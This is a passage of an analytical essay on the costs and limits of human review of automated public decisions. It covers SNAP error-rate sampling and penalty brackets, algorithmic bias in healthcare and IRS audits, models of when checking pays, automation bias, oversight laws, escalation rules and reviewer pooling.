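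A fixed number of reviews costs more per household when a programme shrinks. About 42.1 million people received SNAP in an average month of 2025 but only 36.1 million in July 2026, according to Truthout's *SNAP Participation Losses Far Exceed CBO's Estimates*. A state with more than 60,000 households on SNAP must still review as many cases as before. If the number of households fell by the same proportion as the number of people, and the reviews cost the same, the review cost per household rose by about 17%.

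### From finding causes to setting bills

Until recently, the federal government paid for all SNAP benefits, and the error rate served mainly to guide improvements and to penalise the states with the worst results. Under the 2025 budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, most states will have to pay part of the benefits from October 2027, and their share depends only on the measured payment error rate:

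| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to below 8% | 5% |
| 8% to below 10% | 10% |
| 10% and over | 15% |

For the first year, states can choose between their 2025 and 2026 error rates. After that, the rate from three years earlier applies. States with a rate of 13.33% or more in 2025 or 2026 get a delay, so some of the states with the highest error rates will pay nothing at first.

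Bauer and Schanzenbach point out that the sample is too small for this purpose. The average standard error of a state's rate is about 1.1 percentage points, so a typical 95% confidence interval is 4.4 points wide, while the two middle brackets are only 2 points wide. In 2023, the interval lay entirely within one bracket for only eleven states and Washington, D.C., all with very low or very high rates.

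Illinois had a rate of 9.91% in 2023, just inside the 10% bracket. Bauer and Schanzenbach calculate that if reviewers drew a new sample under the same conditions, the rate would have a 46.4% chance of falling between 10% and 13.32%, which would put Illinois in the 15% bracket. On that year's benefits of $4.5 billion, the difference between the two brackets is about $226 million.

Nebraska's 2025 rate was 5.9%, which the state credits to its teams' diligence and commitment to accuracy (Nebraska DHHS, *Nebraska Reports Low SNAP Payment Error Rate for 2025*). That may be right, but a sample this size can't confirm it. USDA has not yet published the standard error for 2025. If it is still 0.84 points, as in 2023, a state whose true rate is 5.9% has about a 45% chance of measuring 6% or more and having to pay. A state whose true rate is 6.5% has more than a one-in-four chance of measuring less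 than 6% and paying nothing.

The same sample can be adequate for finding out what goes wrong. In 2023, households with both earned and unearned income received 12% of SNAP benefits but accounted for 22% of the dollars paid in error, which suggests that caseworkers should check these households more carefully. That conclusion draws on cases from the whole country, and it would be as useful if the second figure were 20% or 24%. If it were wrong, a state would have wasted some effort and could change course the next year. Assigning penalty brackets, in contrast, requires judging each state separately, and near a boundary a tenth of a point can decide whether a state owes hundreds of millions of dollars.

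The older penalty system, which remains in force, allows for sampling error. A state is liable only if, for two years in a row, there is a 95% probability that its error rate exceeds 105% of the national rate. Sampling error therefore mostly works in the state's favour. The penalty also rises gradually, because it is 10% of the state's benefits multiplied by the excess of its error rate over 6%. Under this formula, the 0.09 percentage points between Illinois and the 10% line would change the penalty by around 400,000 dollars. Penalties are also smaller under the older system. Pennsylvania's for 2023 was 39.5 million dollars, while 15% of its benefits would have been 558 million.

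If a state moved from 1,020 cases to the standard 2,400 and the federal re-reviews grew in proportion, the typical interval would shrink from 4.4 to about 2.8 points, still wider than the middle brackets. Narrowing it to 2 points would take more than four times as many reviews as today and probably cost over 400 million dollars a year nationwide. Even then, a state whose true rate was exactly 8% would be as likely to land above the line as below it. Averaging three years of results would narrow the interval to about 2.5 points without more reviews, but a state that had really improved would wait longer to benefit.

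Bauer and Schanzenbach argue that states can't count on better administration to lower their rates, because year-to-year changes mostly reflect luck. This seems too strong. South Dakota was below 4% in every year with published figures from 2014 to 2023, and sampling luck can't plausibly explain the gap between it and Pennsylvania. Chance matters most for the states in the middle, where the brackets are narrowest.

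They want Congress to repeal the cost shift altogether. Boccia and Turman (2026), in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, oppose even a delay, arguing that states with high error rates should not keep billing federal taxpayers for improper benefits. One can accept this argument about who should pay and still object to the brackets. A charge that rises gradually with the error rate would also give states a reason to improve, without turning a small measurement error into a large bill.

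### How states have responded

State lawmakers introduced roughly 100 bills in 35 states in 2026 in response to the law's SNAP changes, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Are Rushing to Respond As Congress’ SNAP Cost Shift Approaches*. The Center, which favours a delay, warns that many of these bills would make it harder for eligible families to get benefits, often without evidence that they would reduce errors. It also attributes part of the recent fall in participation to states' fear of the new costs. It is hard to tell how large that part is, because the same law also restricted eligibility.

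The cost-sharing formula gives states an incentive to refuse doubtful applications. If a caseworker wrongly approves one, the overpayment raises the payment error rate and possibly the state's bill. A wrongful refusal doesn't change the bill. Reviewers may still find the refusal in the second sample, but the formula doesn't use that sample.

Florida's legislature set aside $4 million for a contractor to analyse eligibility decisions with machine learning, correct wrong ones and identify their causes. WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026) says the effort appears to have had the opposite effect, because the state's preliminary error rate rose from 14.49% to 14.61% over three monthly reports. But those reports cover cases only up to May 2026, and the state did not sign the contract until September. The rise of 0.12 percentage points is also far too small to mean much, because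 the standard error of Florida's rate for the whole of 2023 was 1.18 points.

### Health scores for patients who cost less

A SNAP review takes 8.4 hours because someone has to establish the correct benefit, which isn't in the state's records. When the records contain what an auditor needs, a single analysis can cover every case, and adding another million records takes little more than computing time.

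*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) analysed software that US health systems used to choose patients for a programme of additional care, such as extra nursing support and appointments. The study included all primary-care patients at a large academic hospital who identified as Black (6,079) or white (43,539) and were covered by certain insurance contracts between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if the software gave them a risk score in the top 3%.

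The researchers compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses, an average of 4.8 against 3.8. The software, which did not use race, predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, on the assumption that people who need more care cost more. But Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients, partly because they had poorer access to care, so the software gave them lower scores. In a simulation that removed the health gap, the Black share of the automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

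An ordinary accuracy test would probably have missed the problem, because the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The error was using cost as a stand-in for need. The researchers could find it because they knew what the software predicted and had the scores, the data used to produce them, and separate information on patients' health, including diagnoses and laboratory results. A hospital that sees only the score would have had to link it to its own patient records to repeat the analysis.

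One such analysis can matter well beyond the hospital that supplied the data. Health systems apply this kind of software to about 200 million Americans a year, according to industry estimates cited in the study. After the researchers contacted the developer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same pattern. At equal scores, the Black patients in that group had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the white patients. The developer and the researchers then jointly tested a score that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

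That figure comes from a test on past data, so it does not show how many more Black patients got into a care programme. Since each hospital chooses its own threshold and programme, measuring the repair's effect would require new data from the hospitals that adopted it. In October 2019, New York's health and financial regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software, and told the company to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it.

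### Race and tax audits

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, examined how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chooses whom to audit, using about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and some 780,000 audits. Only about one return in 190 was audited, so a random sample of 1,825 returns would have contained about ten audited returns, far too few to compare groups. This is a good reason to analyse all the records if they are available.

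The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They then used two statistical methods, because treating everyone above some probability as Black would have misclassified many people. The methods err in opposite directions under conditions the researchers could partly check. One weights each return by the estimated probability, and in this case tends to understate the disparity. The other measures how steeply the audit rate rises with that probability, and tends to overstate the disparity. The researchers checked the conditions using taxpayers in North Carolina whose race they knew from voter registration records.

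They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Most of the disparity arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low-income workers. Even among these claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often than others.

A difference in audit rates doesn't by itself prove that the IRS chose badly, since one group might have underreported more tax. Records of ordinary audits can't settle this, because they contain no findings about people the IRS didn't audit. The researchers therefore used results from a separate programme of random IRS audits to build models that predicted underreporting, and simulated different ways of selecting credit claimants. Selecting the returns with the most underreported tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black claimants. Some other aims did raise them, such as avoiding audits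 that find nothing, or looking for wrongly claimed credits rather than all underreported tax. The analysis covered 148 million returns, but it relied on a much smaller set of random audits to show what a better selection would look like.

This work required individual tax returns and audit records, which are confidential under US law, so outsiders could not have done it with public data. The researchers got access through a partnership between Stanford University and the Treasury Department. Developing the new statistical method took considerable expertise, but the IRS could then apply it to later years without designing it again.

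In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that the agency's own initial findings supported the result. That September he announced that the IRS would substantially reduce postal audits focused on the Earned Income Tax Credit and certain other credits. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in 2025. With fewer of these audits, fewer Black taxpayers face one, but the ratio between the groups falls only if the IRS also changes how it selects the remaining cases or shifts its audits towards other taxpayers.

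## When is it worth having a person check each decision?

Checking a random sample of decisions shows how often a system errs but leaves most of the errors uncorrected. To catch the rest, an agency can have a person check every decision before it takes effect, and some laws require this. Whether checking every decision is worthwhile depends on how often the system errs, how much correcting an error is worth, and how good the reviewers are.

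### A model of checking

Juan Mateos-Garcia, a researcher at the British innovation foundation Nesta, set out a small model of this choice in Robohub's *To err is algorithm* (2017). Some of its letters stood for other things in the sampling formulas above. Here a is the software's accuracy, the probability that it decides correctly, r is the reward from a correct decision, and p is the penalty for a wrong one. The expected value of an unchecked decision is

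E = ar − (1 − a)p

Using the software unchecked is worthwhile when a/(1 − a) > p/r, where a is the share of decisions it gets right, p is the cost of an error and r is the return from a correct decision. If an error costs nine times as much as a correct decision brings in, the software has to be right more than 90% of the time.

Now suppose that reviewers check a share k of the decisions, at a cost of c(k) per decision made, and correct every error they see. Each error among the checked decisions becomes a correct decision and earns the reward. The errors among the unchecked ones still incur the penalty:

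Eₛ = ar + (1 − a)kr − (1 − a)(1 − k)p − c(k)

Robohub prints the penalty term as (1 − a)kp, which would charge the organisation for exactly those errors that its reviewers had corrected. This is probably a misprint, because the later equations agree with the version above. Subtracting E from Eₛ shows that checking pays when

(1 − a)k(r + p) > c(k)

The reward and the penalty are added together because correcting an error earns the reward and avoids the penalty. Suppose they add up to 200 euros, a review costs 5 euros, and staff check every decision, so k = 1. At 95% accuracy, the average review gains 10 euros, twice its cost. At 99%, it gains only 2 euros and is not worth doing. The break-even point is 97.5%, where staff review 40 decisions on average, at a total cost of 200 euros, to find one error worth 200 euros.

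Whether it is worth checking each decision doesn't depend on how many decisions there are. If the software is 99% accurate, checking a million decisions costs 5 million euros and gains 2 million, and at ten million decisions both figures are ten times as large. The seriousness of an error matters much more. If correcting an error is worth 20,000 euros, a 5-euro review pays for itself as long as the software errs more than once in 4,000 decisions. If correcting an error is worth 20 euros, the software would have to be wrong more than a quarter of the time.

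If every review costs the same, c(k) equals ck and k cancels out, so the agency should check either every decision or none. This result assumes that all decisions are alike. In practice, some are more doubtful or more serious than others, and an agency can pass only those to its staff. It can also stop making some decisions. In 2017, for example, YouTube blocked adverts on videos with fewer than ten thousand views. Mateos-Garcia suggests that the reward from a good match between an advert and one of these videos was probably low and the possible penalty high.

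He also warns that some penalties arise late or fall on people outside the organisation. If the agency in the example counts only 80 of the 200 euros, because the applicant bears the rest, its break-even accuracy drops from 97.5% to 93.75%. When accuracy is between those two levels, reviews save the agency and its applicants more in total than they cost, but they appear as a net loss in the agency's own accounts.

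### Who ends up on the payroll

Data scientists can improve a program once and the improvement applies to every decision, while supervisors have to check decisions one at a time. Mateos-Garcia concludes that as volume grows, supervision will take up most of an organisation's wage bill. With data scientists who cost 500,000 euros a year and reviews at 5 euros each, the figures are:

| Decisions a year | Cost of checking all of them, euros | Checking as a share of the wage bill |
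|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 500,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 91% |
| 10,000,000 | 50,000,000 | 99% |

His example from the time was Facebook, which was hiring 3,000 people to moderate content, almost a fifth of its workforce.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes the organisation keeps checking the same share of decisions, k. A law that requires a person to make every final decision fixes k at 1. An agency that only wants to know its error rate can let k fall. It needs 1,825 reviews for ten million decisions, which at 5 euros each would make up less than 2% of the wage bill.

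A large wage share also doesn't have to stop an organisation from growing. If reviewers check everything and never err, every decision ends up correct, and each further decision is worth the reward r minus the cost of its review, however inaccurate the software is. With a reward of 50 euros and a review cost of 5, each further decision is worth 45 euros at any volume. Supervision limits growth only if reviews become more expensive, for instance because good reviewers are scarce, or if the remaining decisions are worth less. *To Err is Algorithm* (Mateos-Garcia, 2017), a working paper that develops the model, lists rising supervision costs among the possible limits.

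He also assumes that accuracy falls as volume grows. He expects stranger cases to come up, and people to have more reason to game a system that many others use. Software can also learn from more decisions, but he thinks these problems will eventually outweigh that benefit, which he calls his prior rather than a finding. His example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu outbreaks from web searches and became unreliable when people began to search differently. But that is a case of drift, which could have happened at any volume. The second version of Epic's sepsis score was better than the first, even though it was running in hundreds of hospitals by 2025.

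Accuracy probably depends less on the number of decisions than on where the additional ones come from. Suppose a system makes a million decisions at 99% accuracy, then adds a million in a second region, and overall accuracy drops to 97%. Errors have risen from 10,000 to 60,000, so the second million is only 95% accurate. The agency should check only the new region's decisions, because a review gains 10 euros there but only 2 in the old region, which is less than the review costs. If the agency relied on the average gain of 6 euros, it would check every decision in both regions.

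### Errors that reviewers miss, and errors they add

In the model, reviewers never make mistakes. Mateos-Garcia calls this a very strong assumption and says that fallible reviewers are like less productive ones, so an organisation has less reason to hire them. This comparison accounts for the errors reviewers miss, but not for the correct decisions they change into wrong ones, which may make checked decisions worse than unchecked ones.

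Let d be the share of the software's errors that reviewers correct, and w the share of its correct decisions that they spoil. If a spoiled decision costs as much as a corrected one gains, a review that costs c pays when

(r + p) × [(1 − a)d − aw] > c

With r + p still at 200 euros, the average review gains:

| Accuracy of the software | Perfect reviewer, euros | Corrects 70% of errors, euros | Corrects 70%, spoils 1%, euros |
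|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20.00 | 14.00 | 12.20 |
| 95% | 10.00 | 7.00 | 5.10 |
| 99% | 2.00 | 1.40 | −0.58 |

When the software is 95% accurate, a reviewer who spoils one correct decision in a hundred loses nearly all of the benefit of review above its 5-euro cost. At 99%, the same reviewer does harm even if the review is free, because there are 99 correct decisions for every error. Reviewers improve on the software only if d/w is greater than a/(1 − a), where d is the share of errors they correct, w is the share of correct decisions they spoil, and a is the software's accuracy. They therefore have to be more careful as the software improves.

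The two kinds of mistake often aren't equally harmful. A radiologist who recalls a healthy woman for another scan does less harm than one who misses a cancer. In such cases, w should have its own, lower penalty, and more false alarms are acceptable.

### Rare errors are harder to see

The share of errors that reviewers find may fall as the software improves and errors become rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had untrained people look for tools in cluttered images made to resemble luggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. After many images without a tool, people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one.

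Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months, so that only about 1% of all the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in ordinary work.

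The comparison is imperfect because the six knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on the answer. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made the six less careful, if anything. They also explain that a better test is hardly possible, because radiologists would notice at once if half their ordinary patients had cancer.

A system with a low error rate usually makes many kinds of error, so each kind is rarer still. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players screen luggage for 78 forbidden items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%.

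These tasks all involve searching an image, and checking a benefit decision may be different. A caseworker who recalculates an income from payslips follows the same steps whether errors are common or rare. But skimming a screen for anything odd is much closer to baggage screening, and a caseworker with a few minutes per case may not have time to do more.

The effect is hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, one team tried seven measures, including a second searcher and forced delays. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had more success by spreading the practice out. Students searched 250 displays of Ls for a letter T, which appeared in one in ten. When the researchers mixed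 in 50 more displays with a known T and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the original displays, and false alarms stayed rare. Airports do something similar by adding images of weapons to scans of passengers' bags.

An agency could plant known errors among its cases in the same way. At the ratio in that experiment, this adds a fifth to the reviewers' work, so a 5-euro review would cost 6 euros per real decision. Planting would work best for errors the agency already knows about. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, Becker and colleagues found that the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared among the planted ones, and a new software fault would not appear among them at all. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not increase the share of cancers detected compared with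 using two readers for each case. But two readers cost about twice as much as one.

### Reviewers who follow the software

A reviewer who sees the software's answer before forming a view may adopt it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They believed a new AI product was suggesting the ratings. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

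| Readers | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The column for correct suggestions matters just as much for case review as the right-hand column, which people usually cite. Even the very experienced readers departed from about 18% of the correct suggestions. Software that was right in 28 of 40 cases would score 70% on its own. At the rates in the table, the very experienced readers would score about 71% with it, the moderately experienced 64% and the inexperienced 62%. Only the very experienced readers would do better than someone who accepted every suggestion, by about one percentage point.

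These figures come from a simulated product that was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. The ratings are also partly a matter of judgement, so a departure from the reference answer isn't always a mistake. Still, if the very experienced readers behaved the same way with software that was 95% accurate, their final ratings would be only about 80% accurate.

The software can still help the readers. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a study of people interpreting X-ray images, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 for students). With those numbers, the advice improves the average reader's accuracy unless the AI is wrong about three-quarters of the time or more. This kind of result is useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy software to support its radiologists.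 But an agency that already has the software and is deciding whether to hire reviewers needs to know whether the reviewers improve on it. The same study could easily support buying the software but not hiring the reviewers.

Showing the reviewer the software's reasons is not a reliable remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong answers. It also notes that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, which covers 57 studies, found reports of people accepting wrong recommendations, which lowers d, but also of clinicians dismissing alerts or distrusting the AI, which raises w.

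### Will reviewers notice that the software is getting worse?

Mateos-Garcia gives another reason to keep people involved, which applies even when errors do little harm. If accuracy suddenly drops, reviewers find more errors and can warn everyone that the software needs fixing. Reviews would therefore be useful for more than correcting individual decisions.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* tested whether 48 physicians would notice a diagnostic system becoming less reliable over four blocks of cases. Afterwards, six (12.5%) said they had noticed the decline. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said so. The half who made their own assessment before seeing the AI's recommendation were no more likely to notice. But the physicians' trust in the system fell somewhat, so some may have sensed a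 problem they didn't report.

An organisation with many reviewers doesn't need all of them to notice a problem with the software. If each has a 12.5% chance of noticing it, independently of the others, there is a 93% chance that at least one of twenty will. But a manager who hears from only one reviewer in twenty may well take it for an ordinary complaint. Counting how often reviewers overturn the software each week would probably be more reliable, and takes almost no extra work once they record their decisions. However, the count won't reveal the problem if reviewers have stopped correcting errors because they trust the software.

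### Laws that require a person

Many laws require human oversight without addressing how well it works. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen, including Canada's directive, stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment the software produces a result, which this section calls checking.

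Green argues that most of the evidence is against these policies. A rule against solely automated decisions is easy to satisfy by having someone approve whatever the software suggests. Giving reviewers real discretion doesn't reliably help either. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score. Some guidance also says that if people almost always agree with the software, the decision should count as automated. This pressures reviewers to disagree. If the software is 99% accurate and they override 5% of its decisions, at least four out of five overrides are wrong.

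Green also thinks the policies do harm by making poor software look safe. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing because they were free to disregard it, then upheld a sentence, reasoning that it would have been the same without the score. Green points out that a score that can't change any sentence has no use. When something goes wrong, the reviewer gets the blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time.

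Green doesn't want to leave decisions to software alone. He wants agencies to show that the planned human oversight works before they adopt a system, and then to obtain public approval. In the model, this means measuring d and w instead of assuming that d is 1 and w is 0. Measuring them is cheap at high volume. By the sample-size formula, about 100 planted errors are enough to estimate d to within ten percentage points, and about 1,500 correct decisions are enough to estimate w to within half a point if it is near 1%. Reading these cases costs about 8,000 euros at 5 euros each. Preparing cases with known answers would cost more, but even 80,000 euros would be less than 2% of the 5 million euros that an agency spends on checking a million decisions.

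### What a person can add

The best reply to Green is that a reviewer may know something the software doesn't. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) describes the human overseer as a function that takes the case, the software's output and the person's own expertise, and returns "accept" or "reject". For example, a message on a social network may refer to an event elsewhere, and a moderator who has heard of the event can judge the message better than software that sees only the text.

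Green himself cites a case in which review did better. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software estimates the risk to a child when someone calls the child-welfare hotline, and an evaluation found that staff overrode many of its errors. This may be partly because staff also learn what the caller reported about the family. An official who sees only the data the software used can do better than the software only by judging that data more accurately, which is unlikely if the agency bought the software because it predicts better than staff do.

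Gathering new information costs money, though. A SNAP review, which includes a household interview, costs about 1,571 dollars. Even if one case in four contained an error, reviewing every case would pay only if each correction were worth about 6,300 dollars. This kind of review suits a sample of cases, or high-stakes decisions such as taking a child into care.

The people affected can also supply the information. Someone who objects that the agency has used last year's income tells the reviewer where to look, and errors are probably far more common among contested decisions than among decisions overall. If 30% of objections are justified, a review gains 60 euros in the example above, against 2 euros for a routine check at 99% accuracy. The review is worthwhile even if listening to the person makes it five times as expensive. Green argues that a right to human review puts the burden on people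 already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use it. This is a good reason not to rely on objections alone, but it doesn't make hearing them less worthwhile.

Some people want a human decision for reasons that have little to do with accuracy, such as wanting a person to answer for a refusal or consider unusual circumstances. The model leaves these reasons out unless someone puts a price on them. At 99% accuracy, checking a million decisions costs 3 million euros more than even perfect reviewers could gain by correcting errors. A legislature may reasonably decide that human attention is worth 3 euros per decision, but applicants get little of it if the reviewer has two minutes per case and never speaks to them.

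## How is oversight organised once every case cannot be checked?

Checking ten million decisions at 5 euros each costs 50 million euros. An agency that can't or won't pay this has to choose which cases its staff review. It can send staff only the exceptions, share reviewers between offices, have a separate unit audit a sample, or keep the most demanding checks for the systems that can do the most harm. An agency can combine these arrangements, but they affect costs in different ways.

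### Escalating the exceptions

Escalation means passing selected cases from software to a person. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions an hour and escalates 2% of them, and each of those takes a reviewer six minutes. Twenty cases an hour make 120 minutes of work, or two full-time reviewers. In general, the workload in full-time reviewers is

R = λqt

where λ is the number of decisions per hour, q the share that the system escalates and t the hours per review. Checking every decision would take 100 reviewers, so escalation cuts the work by 98%. But the saving comes only once. If volume doubles, the agency needs four reviewers, unless the escalated share falls to 1%.

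Organisations referred unusual cases to specialists long before they had software. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) uses an economic model to explain why. Learning to solve problems and finding out who can solve a given one are both costly. The cheapest arrangement is often a hierarchy in which ordinary workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest up to specialists. Specialists then spend their time on problems that need their expensive training, and ordinary workers do not have to learn rules they would hardly ever use.

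In a decision system, software takes the place of the model's ordinary workers. This suggests that a larger system has one real economy of scale, because it can keep rarer specialists busy. Suppose a type of case turns up once in 10,000 decisions and takes half an hour. A specialist who works 1,800 hours a year can handle 3,600 such cases, so it takes 36 million decisions a year to occupy one fully. A smaller agency has to pay for idle time or give these cases to someone who knows less about them. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014), a survey of later work, described the evidence on such models as at an early stage, though it had so far confirmed many of their main implications.

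Many cases involve several steps, and software can hand over any of them. For this situation, *The Stochastic Gap* gives the expected cost per case as

C = c_A × E[T] + (c_H − c_A) × Σ D(s)G(s)

Here c_A is the cost of a step that the software takes, c_H the cost of one that a person takes, and E[T] the average number of steps per case. D(s) is the average number of times a case passes through situation s, and G(s) is 1 if the escalation rule sends that situation to a person and 0 if it doesn't. The sum is the average number of escalated steps per case. The equation has no term for volume, so higher volume lowers the cost per case only if it changes one of these quantities.

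In one paper, a rule escalates a step if past records contain too few examples of the situation, if staff used to respond to it in many different ways, or if a lot of money is at stake. A higher volume of decisions provides more examples, so the first reason should become rarer. It was already very rare in the paper's data, which covered 1.6 million recorded steps from a multinational company's purchasing. Only about 1% of steps were in situations with fewer than 200 examples, and the rule required only 50. More data of the same kind would therefore hardly have reduced the number of escalations.

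The researchers simulated a simple program that always took the most common next step, and tested it on about 50,000 later purchases. They varied how much disagreement among past staff the rule would tolerate before it called in a person:

| Escalation rule | Steps passed to a person, per case | Cases completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3.02 | 55.6% |
| Medium | 2.26 | 49.6% |
| Loose | 1.90 | 45.2% |

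A case counts as safe if every step either went to a person or matched what staff had done. Some of the mismatches may have been harmless, and the test assumes that people never err, but it still allows a comparison between the strict rule and the looser one, which sends fewer steps to people. If a step costs 5 euros when a person handles it and 10 cents when the software does, switching to the looser rule saves 5.49 euros per case. About ten more cases in a hundred then go wrong, so the switch is worthwhile only if a failed case does less than about 53 euros' worth of harm.

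The share of escalated steps also understates how many cases a person has to handle. In the full set of purchases, the medium rule left 72% of steps to the software, but only half of the cases ran from start to finish without a person. Under the strict rule, the software could take 53% of the steps but complete only 7% of the cases.

### Software that is wrong without knowing it

A worker who can't solve a problem usually notices, but software can report high confidence when it is wrong, and a rule based on confidence then won't escalate the case. *READY or Not*, a Scale AI paper by Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), measured how much this affects the number of reviews.

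Researchers had 16 AI systems answer 750 questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system also reported its confidence in each answer. The researchers used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system, below which a clinician would review the answer. They used the other half to test whether the software and the reviewers together would reliably be right at least 76% of the time. The researchers assumed that reviewers would be right in 90% of the cases they received, instead of having clinicians review the answers.

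If software keeps a share c of the cases and gets a share a of those right, and reviewers get a share h of the others right, the combined accuracy is

ca + (1 − c)h

Two of the systems were almost equally accurate on their own but needed very different amounts of review. The third row of the table follows from this formula:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
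| Cases sent to a reviewer | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy on the cases it kept | 78% | 84% |
| Combined accuracy | 82.8% | 85.6% |

Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were right, so fewer reviews produced a better result. At 1,000 cases an hour and six minutes per review, it would need 30 reviewers, while the other system would need 39. Both systems ended up well above 76% because the researchers built in a safety margin.

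Among the 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well a system's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. An agency that compares products by accuracy alone therefore can't tell how many reviewers each will need. Gemini-3.1-Pro produced only five different confidence levels, and the only threshold that met the researchers' requirement was one that sent every case to a person.

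The assumption that reviewers are right 90% of the time is probably generous, because the cases that software is unsure of tend to be harder than average. Sonnet 5 would still have passed the test with reviewers who were right 68% of the time, whereas GPT-5.4 needed reviewer accuracy of 81%. When the target was 85%, the five-point margin raised the required accuracy to 90%, which was the reviewers' assumed accuracy, so every system had to send them more than 90% of its cases.

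Even Sonnet 5, the better system, would decide 704 of 1,000 cases without escalating them to a person, and would get about 114 of those wrong. An agency that reviews only escalated cases will miss these errors, so it also needs to review a random sample of the cases that the software decided alone.

### Pooling reviewers

Two reviewers can handle twenty six-minute cases an hour only if the cases arrive at regular intervals. Real cases arrive irregularly. When none are waiting, the reviewers lose time that they can't make up later, and the queue keeps growing. The agency therefore needs spare staff, and a common approximation for the total is

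R + β√R

If cases arrive independently of one another, the number that need attention at any moment averages R, with a standard deviation of about √R. The agency chooses β according to how much waiting it will accept. With β = 1, roughly one case in four arrives when all reviewers are busy.

The formula gives 3.4 for a workload of two, so the agency needs four people. It gives six for a workload of four, so doubling the volume raises the number of staff by half. The spare staff are a smaller share of a larger team, but the workload grows in proportion to volume.

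An agency can get the same benefit without growing if it combines its teams. Ten separate teams, each with a workload of nine, need 9 + 3 = 12 people each, or 120 in total. One pooled team has a workload of 90 and needs 90 + 9.5, or about 100 people. Pooling saves a sixth of the salaries in this example, and it could never save more than a quarter, because the work still requires 90 people. Waiting times also fall. If review times also vary randomly, a case that has to wait will wait about two minutes in a separate team and 36 seconds in the pooled one.

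The agency loses local knowledge when it pools reviewers. A caseworker in a fishing town may know how boat crews are paid and read their payslips quickly, while a colleague in a national centre has to look it up. In the example, pooling stops saving staff once the lost knowledge makes the average review about 22% longer, or 7.3 minutes instead of six. Pooled reviewers may also make more mistakes, which can cost more than the extra minutes. In hospitals, local differences can be large. Epic's sepsis score needed very different alert thresholds in different health systems, so a central team would have to know which hospital each alert came from.

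Pooling also helps only if the teams are busy at different times. When a faulty update makes the software escalate too many cases in every office at once, no team has anyone to spare. It may be best to keep common cases in the local offices and pool only the rare ones, which is also the optimal division of labour in Garicano's model.

### A separate audit unit

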